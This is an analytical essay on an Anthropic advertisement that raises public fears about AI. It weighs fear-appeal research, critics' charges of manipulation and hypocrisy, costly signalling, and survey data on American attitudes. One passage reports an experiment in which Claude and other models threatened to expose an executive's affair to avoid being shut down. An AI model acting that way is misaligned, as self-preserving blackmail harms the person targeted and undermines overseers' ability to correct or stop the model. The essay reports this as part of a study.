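The film gives viewers nothing to do, though Anthropic's announcement asks them to send in a question. That is easy, but it doesn't by itself protect someone who fears that nobody can stop a dangerous AI. The question might have some effect, but only if Anthropic decides to act on it. The campaign doesn't suggest a law to support or a regulator to write to.

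A fear appeal can also recommend something less practical. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* lists buying, believing and supporting among the things fear appeals ask people to do. The film's unspoken recommendation could be to trust Anthropic or use Claude. One possible defense of that advice is that customers who choose a careful company give it more influence over a dangerous technology. The film doesn't make this argument, so viewers would have to supply it.

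One well-known theory predicts that a message with a large threat and no convincing remedy can backfire. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people act on a danger if they see a way out. Otherwise they try to manage their fear by avoiding the message, playing down the threat or rejecting what they heard. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes research from 1953 in which Janis and Feshbach identified another defensive reaction, aggression towards the communicator. The mockery of Anthropic fits that description, but people would also mock an ad that deserved it, and treating all hostility as defensive would mean dismissing critics who are right.

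### What fear does in experiments

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none.

The average effect was d = 0.29, meaning that the groups with the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations further in the direction it recommended. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

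The effect was larger when the message included a statement about efficacy, when it showed a severe threat that the audience was exposed to, and when it recommended doing something once instead of repeatedly. Messages without an efficacy statement still did not backfire. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that they had found no identifiable circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That counts against the idea that the hard questions ad drew ridicule because it offered no remedy. But *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long debate in which researchers who oppose fear appeals argue that they work only in very rare cases.

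The figure of 0.29 does not apply to Anthropic's film. Most of the experiments dealt with health or safety, where the risk is often well measured and the advice is for the audience's own good. They also measured opinions about the danger or the recommended action, whereas the main result of a brand film is what people think of the sender. An anti-smoking poster can succeed by making people think worse of smoking, even if they think no better of the health department.

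*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, cites an earlier meta-analysis in which emotional advertising affected people's views of a brand more than their intention to buy. So if the film changed anything, it probably changed opinions of Anthropic more than sales of Claude. But the finding concerns emotion in general and doesn't show whether fear would help or hurt Anthropic.

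It may also matter whether people believe the sender. Tannenbaum and colleagues included a 1975 experiment by Fukada about getting tested for syphilis. When the message contained little about efficacy, the frightening version had an effect of 0.58 from a credible source and −0.19 from a less credible one. A later experiment by de Hoog and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction. Both used small groups, so neither is conclusive, but Fukada's result is unfavorable for a company whose critics mainly say they don't trust it.

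### The charge of manipulation

Critics rarely spelled out the charge in full. It needs at least these premises:

1. The images arouse dread.
2. The dread goes beyond anything the film gives viewers reason to feel.
3. Viewers credit the brand with the relief that follows.

If all of these are true, Anthropic has improved its reputation by playing on people's feelings without giving them reasons, and it is fair to call that manipulation.

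Nobody has published a measurement of how much dread the film arouses. The people who joked about it online do not seem to have been frightened, and critics who call an ad manipulative usually mean that it will manipulate other people. The makers clearly wanted viewers to feel uneasy, though, since they opened with a burning house. Anthropic could still have tried to manipulate viewers and failed, but the jokes suggest that the film affected its audience less than these critics assume.

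A better test than whether the film gives evidence for the dread it causes is whether a well-informed person would be about as worried as the film is meant to make its viewers. The film contains only questions and photographs, so any dread would fail the evidence test. But so would a road-safety film that shows a wrecked car without accident statistics, which is acceptable because viewers already know that cars crash. The cemetery is harder to defend than the shot of software scanning faces, which passes the better test easily because such software exists, or the question about jobs, which also passes because nobody can yet answer it with confidence.

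### The headstones as an argument

Together, the line about brakes and the shot of the cemetery roughly mean that a great many people might die if AI became dangerous and nobody could stop it. Serious people believe that, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed the possibility in public. A critical Mother Jones article on AI advertising mentions an essay in which he considered how to "buy time" before AI might enslave or destroy humanity.

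The speaker asks who will hit the brakes "if we need to", which leaves open whether we will need to. The photograph of graves shows how bad the outcome could be, but not how likely it is. The film also doesn't explain why an AI might need stopping, why stopping it might be hard, or how it could kill anyone.

The graves in the advertisement only symbolise the danger of AI, because the people buried there died of other causes, whereas a wrecked car in a road-safety film is an example of the danger itself. Viewers who already know the argument about losing control of AI will recognise the reference, as Landymore did at once, but those who have never heard the argument learn only that AI has something to do with death.

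A widely shared joke mocked Anthropic for raising the subject by showing "300 American gravestones for half a second". The brevity makes the image less informative, because nobody can think through an argument in half a second. It also makes the image less alarming than it sounds in a written description.

The critics have a point about the headstones, because the film does not justify any dread the shot arouses. One more sentence about who can shut down an AI system today, and how, would have helped a great deal, and few organisations are better placed than Anthropic to write it.

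### Who gets the credit for the relief

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes how a fear appeal should work. The threat makes people tense, they want relief, and the message offers a solution. The hopes in the second half of Anthropic's film do not address the fears, so any relief comes from the faster pace and the gentler pictures.

Viewers might still associate that relief with Claude. Ferri's headline describes fear as becoming a brand strategy, and the objection that talk of risk turns into branding applies to far more than this film. But the strategy might not work for Anthropic. A company that sells smoke alarms can show a burning house because it did not start the fire, whereas Anthropic builds the technology that the film makes frightening, so viewers could as easily blame the brand as thank it.

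Researchers could settle this by showing the whole film to one group, only the hopeful half to another, and the film without the headstones to a third, then asking each group how much it trusted Anthropic. If the group that saw the whole film trusted Anthropic no more than the group that saw only the hopeful half, the frightening images would not be increasing trust in the company.

### Fears that people already had

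Anthropic's defenders can reply that the film did not invent these fears. Hall opened her review by saying that everyone has questions about AI, whether they welcome it or worry about their jobs. Anthropic says it asked 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns in the first round of a public survey. The Mother Jones article cites independent surveys by the Pew Research Center in which only 17 percent of Americans believed AI would affect their lives positively, while half expected it to harm people's ability to form meaningful relationships.

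A cheerful ad would have hidden all this. The same article criticises AI companies for doing so in campaigns that use cosy images to reassure viewers they have nothing to fear. Cheerful ads can also attract ridicule. Google withdrew one in which a father asked its Gemini assistant to write his daughter's letter to an Olympic athlete, after viewers asked why anyone would give that job to a machine.

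This is a good defence of the film's words but a weaker one of its pictures, which Anthropic and its agency chose. An advertisement can also leave people who already hold a fear more afraid than the evidence warrants.

Anthropic could have raised these worries without using either headstones or cheerful images. Its campaign website pairs Kamille's question about medical diagnosis with a portrait of Kamille. The film could have done the same with every speaker, which would have kept all the worries and removed most of the dread, though it would probably have made the commercial duller.

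### Reminders of death

If Roemmele's argument were right, the charge of manipulation would be much stronger. If a glimpse of graves reliably changed people's attitudes without their noticing, it would matter much less that the shot was short or that some viewers laughed.

The idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people cling to the values of their culture to protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die. In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues asked some American participants to imagine their own death and others to imagine watching television. The participants then judged the writers of two essays, one in favour of the United States and one against it. Those who had thought about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly.

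Many published studies reported similar effects, and the theory entered textbooks, but the early evidence was weaker than this suggests. The first experimental test, in 1989, had only 32 participants. The psychology blog Replication Index points out that hardly any published results in this field go in the opposite direction. Results from small samples vary widely, so some studies should have found the opposite by chance even if the effect is real. The lack of such findings suggests that disappointing results went unpublished.

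*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes a much larger attempt to repeat the 1994 experiment, in which 21 laboratories across the United States tested more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories, chosen at random, designed their own version from the published description. The rest followed a procedure that the organisers had worked out with several of the original researchers and other experts. The organisers wanted to learn whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, but they could not find out because neither group of laboratories produced the effect.

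The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. By the same calculation as before, a person who had thought about death would show a stronger pro-American preference than a person who had not about 52 times in 100.

Chatard and colleagues disputed the result, arguing that the preregistered plan required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they excluded the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Most of their analyses produced evidence against the effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find it. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that the timing may have mattered, since the laboratories collected their data around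 the 2016 presidential election. One of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at that time.

Other replications have failed too. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) pooled a series of their own replications in *Not so terrifying after all* and found no effect significantly different from zero. Mortality salience may still be real under some conditions, but it is not one of the most robust findings in social psychology, and Roemmele was wrong to present it that way.

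The more modest claim that writing about one's own death prompts other thoughts of death has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, used data from about 3,400 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Some wrote about their own death and others about dental pain, and then they all filled in the missing letters of words such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Six of the words could be about death, and students who had written about dying completed an average of 0.17 more of them that way than the others did. The effect was weaker among students who first read an article about a renovated hotel. Rife and colleagues suggested that researchers can prompt thoughts of death without changing anyone's view of the world.

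The headstones may therefore bring death to mind for a moment. But the students had to describe what would happen to them as they died, whereas the film shows a cemetery for about half a second and soon moves on to happier things.

The original theory predicts that people will hold more firmly to what they already value. Even if it is correct, it doesn't clearly predict that the graves would help Anthropic, because a viewer who distrusts technology companies might trust them less after seeing the cemetery. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested three predictions the theory makes about fear appeals that mention death, and the data supported none of them. Of the 248 samples in their collection, 89 had seen such a message.

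### A better-liked film with the same turn

Anthropic's first "Keep thinking" film, a 90-second advertisement from September 2025, also moves from gloom to hope. It opens on a falling piano, a city losing its lights and a speeding ambulance, while a voice repeats that there has "never been a worse time". The voice then says there has never been a better time to have a problem, and people climb, dance, mend bicycles and launch a rocket. White lines representing Claude trace their movements.

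Much of the press liked it. In *AI might finally have its first good ad campaign*, Griffin complained that the industry had previously marketed AI by telling people they would die or lose their jobs, with "no real call to action". He praised the new film for its simple idea that the world has many problems and AI can help with them. His complaint about the older marketing also fits the hard questions ad rather well.

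The reception of the two films differed mainly in general and technology journalism, where the 2026 film got headlines such as Nield's. The advertising trade press admired both films, and "Keep thinking" also met hostility, in the Mother Jones article. Anthropic also became a much bigger company, and a bigger target for criticism, in the ten months between the two films.

Still, the films differ in ways that could explain a different response. A falling piano is a cartoon danger, unlike a cemetery. The 2025 film also encourages viewers to take a problem to Claude. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* described the aim as presenting the assistant as a safe way to tackle complex challenges, not as a replacement for critical thinking. Viewers who doubt this can test it by trying the product.

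The biggest difference is that AI is the source of the trouble in the hard questions ad. AI does not cause the blackout or the ambulance call in "Keep thinking", so that ad can present Claude as help. Axios thought Anthropic had learned in 2025 from Apple's "Crush", a commercial in which a hydraulic press flattens paint, cameras and musical instruments to form an iPad. Like the hard questions ad, "Crush" showed the company's own product as the cause of the damage. Many artists hated it, and Apple withdrew it and apologised.

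## Whether a company should advertise its own worries about AI

An honest warning about AI can still come from the wrong sponsor. Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worried about advanced AI for some twenty years. He called it "seriously bad" to make talk of AI risk part of a campaign for Anthropic's image. Bensinger thinks the worst fears in the ad are justified, and his complaint would apply even if all of them were.

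Before the film came out, Bensinger complained that Anthropic warned the public too quietly. He wanted to judge the company by its average statement, weighted by how hard it tries to make each one visible, so a frightening paragraph deep in a long essay would count for little. He wrote that Anthropic had never put an urgent banner on its front page plainly telling people about the danger and asking them to write to their congressman. Dario Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but only when an interviewer asked him on stage, and Bensinger doubted that anyone outside the field knew what the phrase meant.

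He granted that Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI but thought this a poor standard. He argued that a company whose product endangers everyone can't begin to justify building it without raising "the loudest possible alarm bells". He accused Anthropic of "poisoning the commons" with messages that made the situation sound like business as usual.

### How a true warning could do harm

One way to spell out the objection to the film is with three premises:

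1. The public needs to judge the risks of AI on their merits.
2. People learn to discount what advertisements tell them.
3. When warnings about AI appear in advertisements, people also discount those warnings when they hear them elsewhere.

If all three hold, Anthropic has damaged not only its own credibility but also that of others, such as scientists, officials and Bensinger's colleagues. A company could do this without meaning any harm, because most of the damage falls on others.

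The first premise describes an ideal, though hardly anyone would reject it. Few people can assess the technical arguments about whether we could lose control of an AI system, so most rely on sources they trust. That makes Bensinger's worry more serious, since people who rely on testimony lose a great deal when they stop believing it. An advertisement could help them judge for themselves by directing them to the arguments, but Anthropic's campaign mainly directs them to other people's questions.

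The second premise is truer of some advertising than of the rest. Audiences have more reason to doubt a claim that flatters the seller than an admission that hurts the seller. ContentGrip's *Anthropic turns AI skepticism into brand strategy* credits the film with using this difference, arguing that a question "can feel more honest than a claim" to an audience tired of cheerful promises. But listeners may disagree about whether a worry is an admission, because "Our product might be dangerous" can also sound like a boast about how powerful the product is.

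The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which has the least evidence. Insurers have long advertised with pictures of house fires, and people still believe the fire brigade. The comparison is imperfect, because people know that houses burn but have never seen an AI take over the world. A discredited messenger may do more damage when people can't check the danger against experience.

A later event counts against Bensinger's third premise. In September 2026, two months after the film came out, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon warning of an AI apocalypse passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Fortune doubted that the argument explained the difference, and pointed to the post's reach and a public more open to the subject. Views don't measure belief, and Coxon might have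 had an even better hearing without the film. Still, the film plainly hadn't exhausted people's interest in such warnings. People may distinguish between someone who has just left a job and a company with something to sell. If so, their distrust stays with the advertiser, and the premise fails.

### Whether silence would be better

Anthropic's defenders can reply that silence would mislead the public more than a slick film does. The developers know more than anyone else about their systems, so if they kept their worries to themselves, people would reasonably conclude that they had none.

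An August article in Fortune (2026) came close to arguing that the company should keep quiet about its worries. It drew on the way airlines advertise, since a passenger who hears an airline talk about crashes thinks about crashes. Amodei's warnings had worked on engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence, but Fortune thought the same approach might be turning everyone else against AI. In August remarks quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Amodei disagreed that the warnings were the main cause of public hostility.

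Fortune's advice may be commercially sound, but following it would deprive the public of information about AI that it has few other ways of getting. When airlines stay silent about the dangers of flying, passengers can still learn about them from public investigators, who examine crashes and publish what they find. But much of what outsiders know about the most advanced AI systems comes from the companies that make them.

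The reply doesn't apply to Bensinger, who wants more warning. But by his own measure, a statement broadcast during a World Cup quarter-final should count for far more than a technical report that few people finish. If Anthropic had bought the same airtime to say plainly that its technology might kill a great many people, and to ask viewers to demand a law, that would also have been an advertisement, and close to the banner he asked for. So advertising can't be the whole problem. He has better reason to reject a vague warning that includes no call to action but earns the company that paid for it credit for being concerned.

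### The charge that fear is a sales pitch

Other critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport made this charge in a New York Times essay in June 2026, a month before the film. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) reproduces much of the essay.

Newport was writing about "When A.I. Builds Itself", an Anthropic report on the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. Anthropic hoped for "enormous good" from this and worried about people "losing control". It said the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Newport pointed out that Anthropic wanted to slow down only "if it were possible" and expected to keep going as long as the "least cautious" developers did, though much of the public had read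 the report as a call to pause.

He was right that Anthropic had not proposed to stop. But wanting the option to stop is still a definite position, because a way of stopping has to exist before anyone can use it. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as stopping and find some way to check that the others had stopped.

Newport calls this kind of talk "doom trolling" and offers two explanations for it. The first is that the companies believe their systems might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, in which case he says they must stop work at once and lobby for everyone else to stop. The second is that they don't believe it and are frightening millions of people for money. He thinks both would be monstrous. In the second case, he lists impressing investors before going public and attracting engineers who share these fears as possible motives. He also cites the investor David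 Sacks, who suggested that Anthropic was scaring governments into rules that would hold back smaller competitors.

In remarks to the BBC quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender described AI companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks they distract from harm the companies are already doing to workers and the environment.

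The hard questions ad fits this charge only in part. Its grim lines about AI needing brakes and taking almost all the jobs do flatter the product by implying that it is powerful. But it is hard to see how a speaker who wants to know why "we have to have this stuff" makes the company seem more powerful. The worry about who will benefit from AI also concerns how companies use the technology now, which is one of the things Bender argues people should discuss.

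As with Altman's joke, we can't judge whether the claim is true from the motive behind it. Anthropic could profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one, so anyone who wants to show that it has overstated the danger has to examine the danger itself.

### The charge of hypocrisy

"Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" is a strange question for a film paid for by a company that is speeding up AI development. Newport asks his readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might start bursting into flames, and adding that it could do nothing because automotive technology was too important to slow down. He argues that no ordinary manufacturer would behave like this, and that AI companies should take responsibility for their products as others do.

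The comparison with Ford leaves out competitors. Ford could prevent deaths from fires in its trucks by no longer making them, but if Anthropic stopped making AI, everyone would still be exposed to whatever OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories built next. Anthropic made essentially this point in its remark about the least cautious developers. Newport's two explanations omit the possibility that a company could believe both that the danger is real and that its own departure wouldn't reduce it.

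Whether that belief is correct depends on facts that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 percent without Anthropic. If its safety research lowers the chance to 9 percent, leaving would be a mistake. If its competition makes other companies hurry and raises the chance to 11 percent, Newport is right that it should leave. Newport says the company should stop under every reasonable ethical system, but under one that considers consequences, the answer depends on which of these figures is closer to the truth.

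Anthropic's excuse is flawed because all its competitors can use it too. If each company points to the others, nobody slows down. The natural solution is an agreement that binds them all, so a company that relies on this excuse has a particular duty to help bring one about. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei, signed in late July. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

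A hypocrite can still be right, as a chain-smoking doctor is when he tells patients to give up cigarettes. The question about brakes would be worth asking no matter who paid to broadcast it, and Anthropic attributes the film's words to members of the public. But Anthropic already had a partial answer. It had said in June, a month earlier, that no brake on the whole industry existed and that it didn't intend to stop alone. Anthropic was being coy when it broadcast the question without that answer, which is a smaller fault than insincerity and easier to prove.

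### Critics who disagree with one another

These accusations don't fit together well. Bensinger thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic plays it down, while Newport suspects the company of exaggerating it. They could both be right about different statements, but hardly about the same one. The charge of hypocrisy holds only if Anthropic believes its own warnings, since a company that considers its product harmless doesn't act against its beliefs by building it.

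Newport avoids the contradiction by presenting hypocrisy and exaggeration as alternatives. A company with thousands of employees might be guilty of both, if its researchers are frightened and its marketing department finds their fear useful.

The critics also want different things, so no script could have satisfied them all. Bensinger wants Anthropic to shout its worries, while Newport wants it to explain what its products are for and what they cost, as a truck maker does. No rewrite would satisfy a viewer who thinks the company shouldn't be building the technology at all. These critics can still all agree that Anthropic shouldn't have broadcast this version.

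### Cheap talk and costly signals

Nobody can directly observe what a company believes, but people can ask what it gives up by making a statement. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, even if it is false. It may be true, but it gives a doubtful listener no further reason to believe it. A costly signal is a sacrifice that the speaker would be unlikely to make unless the claim behind it were true.

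However much a company spends, a signal is costly in this sense only if the company expected to lose by it commercially. Let *C* be the cost of an act, *B* what the company expects to gain from it in sales and reputation, and *S* the extra value a sincerely worried company places on warning the public. An insincere company will go ahead whenever *B* is greater than *C*, and a sincere one whenever *B* + *S* is greater than *C*. The act therefore distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one only if *C* falls between *B* and *B* + *S*.

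The film probably fails this test, because an insincere company could easily have thought it worth trying. Its cost is unknown, but $30 million would have been a thousandth of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which State of Brand reported as $30 billion for April. A campaign that raised revenue by a tenth of one percent for a year would have covered that cost, before the expense of serving the new customers.

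ContentGrip called the film "a promise with operational consequences", because a brand that claims to be thoughtful makes its later lapses easier to criticise. Fast Company Middle East similarly noted that when a company presents itself as the better choice, people will judge all its later advertising against that claim. This would be a greater risk for an insincere company than for a sincere one, provided that people remember the promise and notice when the company breaks it.

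Anthropic's June statement on pausing was weak evidence that it was willing to pause, because it committed the company to nothing until other developers agreed to slow down. If Anthropic thought they never would, it could promise to join them without giving anything up. Amodei's signature on the July letter had the same weakness, though it made it harder for him to oppose such an agreement later. Unilateral steps are more convincing. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei described some that Anthropic had taken in his second essay on pacing the frontier. Those steps are convincing to the extent that they slow Anthropic down while its competitors carry on.

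The best evidence comes from the company's quarrel with the American government, which began over the limits Anthropic placed on military uses of Claude. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic sued in March 2026, and OpenAI took a government contract of its own. Giving way would have been cheaper in the short run. Fast Company Middle East observed that the fight added to Claude's reputation as the good guy, so *B* was not zero. But picking a fight with so large a customer in the hope of good publicity would have been a considerable gamble for a company that cared only about money.

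Some other acts are harder to classify. Anthropic gives up revenue by keeping advertisements out of Claude, but less than OpenAI would give up by doing the same. In its July announcement, Anthropic listed free models for scientists and a fellowship that places young Claude users with nonprofits as part of its public mission. Both cost money, but they also teach people to use Claude. Software companies have long been generous to universities for the same reason.

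Anthropic also warned investors in its S-1, the registration document it filed before selling shares to the public. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the company added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz found this a highly scary sentence to read in such a document. It supports the June report, since Anthropic repeated a similar concern where it could be sued for false statements. However, companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1 to protect themselves from those same lawsuits, and some investors will have read this one as excellent news about the product.

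### Sincere worry and insufficient care

Together, these acts make it likely that many people at Anthropic, including its leaders, are really worried about AI. The company issued warnings years before it bought its first advertisement. Some employees have also made personal sacrifices because of their concern. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his departure probably did not help sell Claude.

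Anthropic has also publicised results that make its product look bad. In one experiment, Claude and other models played an assistant at a fictional company and threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The remark, which Willison (2026) posted in March, sounds like it came from someone who believes in the danger and is frustrated that others don't. It also supports the suspicion that Anthropic chooses evidence for its emotional effect, and the cemetery in the film has much the same purpose.

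The company's record is weaker on whether it takes as much care as its worries call for. Bensinger's most telling example is testimony in which Amodei told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and best approached through more immediate ones. Bensinger could not reconcile this with Amodei's expectation that very powerful AI would arrive within years. Someone who believes that the danger is near and that the public should hear about it has no good reason to tell legislators it is distant.

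Bensinger also accused Anthropic of lying when it presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as binding. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic must have as its models become more capable, in tiers modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. "Lying" is a strong word, since a company may sincerely make a promise and later abandon it. But if Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, the policy is a credible signal of the company's worries only while the company sticks to it under pressure.

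Bensinger complained that Amodei had argued earlier and louder than any other AI chief executive for racing China, and had dismissed the possibility of an agreement. If that is fair, Amodei had been helping to make the June statement's condition, "if it were possible", harder to meet. This makes the July letter look better, because by signing it Amodei publicly supported the kind of international effort that Bensinger had accused him of undermining.

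What the company tells different audiences is another reason for caution. When Anthropic filed its S-1 in October, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *AI #192* that its messages to investors differed from its other rhetoric, and called it a frustrating company whose actions often seem in tension with each other. Some difference is normal, since investors and television viewers want to know different things, but a company that is sincerely worried should tell both audiences about the worry.

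### The same film from a charity

If a charity with nothing to sell had released the same film, with its own name at the end instead of Claude's, the charge of hypocrisy would disappear, because the charity would not be speeding up AI development. So would the suspicion that the film used fear to make a product look powerful. Bensinger's objection would lose most of its force, since the film would no longer tie AI risk to the image of a company that creates it.

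The film would still have its other faults, such as showing headstones without explanation and offering hopes that are unrelated to the fears it raises. People who laughed at the graves would probably have laughed anyway.

If a charity had released this film, viewers would have expected it to ask them for something. After 90 seconds of questions, they would have wondered whether the charity wanted a donation, a signature or a letter to a politician, and a film that ended with a person gazing at the sea would have seemed unfinished. Nobody misses such a request in a brand advertisement, because its purpose is to leave a good impression. The lack of a request is perhaps the clearest sign that Anthropic made this film for its image, even if it also wanted to hear from the public.

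Some charities of this kind already pay to put their warnings in front of people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that one of them, ControlAI, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration brought 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow had 1.8 million. The quarter-final during which Anthropic's film ran had an average American audience more than sixteen times as large as the SciShow episode's. If companies left all the warnings to charities, many people might never come across one.

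A charity with nothing to sell still has an interest in raising alarm, because it needs donors and alarm can bring in donations. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants concerned with AI risk. It said this money had created a supply of trained people, some of whom went to work inside AI companies. Bensinger makes the same complaint about Anthropic in particular. Viewers would have fewer reasons to suspect the charity's film than Anthropic's, but they would still do well to find out who had paid for it.

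## Whether advertising can win public trust

People trust a company when they expect it to behave well, but it deserves their trust only if it does. An advertisement can change what people expect, but it can't make the company's safety tests more careful, except perhaps indirectly, if the company makes a public promise and then feels bound to keep it.

More trust can leave people worse off. If a persuasive film works equally well for a careless AI company and a careful one, viewers trust both more but are no better at telling them apart, and those who believe the careless one would have been safer staying suspicious. An advertisement can improve people's judgement only by giving them something true that they can check. The "Hard Questions" ad contains little such information, but Anthropic's announcement of it came with a promise to report publicly on what the company does, and people can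 check whether Anthropic keeps that promise.

### How Americans see AI and the companies behind it

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent of American adults think the technology is moving too quickly. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 27 percent answered "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". Majorities in both parties were worried about the pace, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

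A second national poll that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (wording given in Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). It found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Because the question says "could potentially", someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The total of 73 percent therefore does not mean that most Americans expect AI to kill them.

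Neither result measures trust. Quinnipiac came closer when it asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent said not at all, 29 percent said not so much, and only 3 percent said a lot. The question treated these leaders as a group, so the poll can't show whether Anthropic's are trusted more than the others.

The polls also can't show how the film affected opinion of AI, because a great deal else happened in the six months between them. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September, after the film, 53 percent did. The share expecting more good was 34 percent both times.

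The September poll is even harder to compare with Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), because Pew let people answer "not sure". In February, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 16 percent were not sure. If those 16 percent had been required to choose, Pew's figure could have been anywhere from 63 to 79 percent. The September figure was 64 percent, with only 1 percent outside the poll's three answers, so the two figures could look alike even if opinion had changed.

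### What Anthropic's surveys can represent

Anthropic had studied public opinion before it promised to respond to it. The first Anthropic Public Record, published four weeks before the film, reported the views of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov surveyed them online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, set quotas for age, gender, education and race, and weighted the answers to match the population.

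The national margin of error was only 0.6 points, but YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, so it has some of the weaknesses of any self-selected sample. Roser left all such opt-in panels out of his comparison because they can give badly biased results. In one that he cites, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent in Pew's randomly recruited panel. Quotas correct for known differences, such as age, but not for a different attitude to technology. The sample also leaves out Americans who aren't online.

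With those reservations, the survey gives a reasonable picture of what Americans hoped for and feared in late 2025. When respondents chose three hopes from a list of 17, 48 percent included curing diseases. The most common fear was job loss, at 64 percent, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" as worried, so the percentages for fears include many people who were only mildly concerned.

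People were less worried about AI "going rogue". Anthropic asked about 20 possible harms, and for each one outside the top three, including this one, a majority said they weren't worried. That seems hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 73 percent, though the ten months of alarming news between the surveys may partly explain the difference. The questions also differed, and people are likely to take a danger more seriously when an interviewer asks about it by itself than when it is one of 20 items on a screen. The order of the fears was the same in both surveys. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. The ad pairs its most frightening picture, the cemetery, with the line about brakes, although Anthropic's own data suggested that jobs worried more people.

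Only 15 percent of the survey's respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government got 20 percent and independent experts 43 percent. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these results. The results also mean that the company knew how little the public trusted AI companies when it paid to broadcast a film that begins by asking whether AI can be trusted.

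The other large survey, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, reached a very different group. The company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. Claude conducted the interviews in 70 languages, then sorted the answers into categories and picked out representative quotations, which the company's researchers reviewed before publication.

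The largest group, about 19 percent, mainly wanted AI to help them do better work. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable, at 27 percent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22 percent. Only 7 percent mentioned AI escaping control or wiping people out. They raised it without being read a list of dangers, so the figure should be lower than in a poll that offers one.

Two thirds of the interviewees were positive about AI overall. Roser reports that only 9 percent of Americans in Pew's June survey were more excited than concerned. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a gap is to be expected, since the interviewees already used Claude and were willing to spend time talking to it about AI. Anthropic acknowledged this and added that the interview asked about hopes before concerns, which may have made people dwell on the positive. The film reverses that order. The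 interviews are good evidence of the kinds of hopes and fears users have, but they can't show how common those views are among people who avoid AI, who are presumably the hardest to win over.

### Jeff Beer's case against relying on advertising

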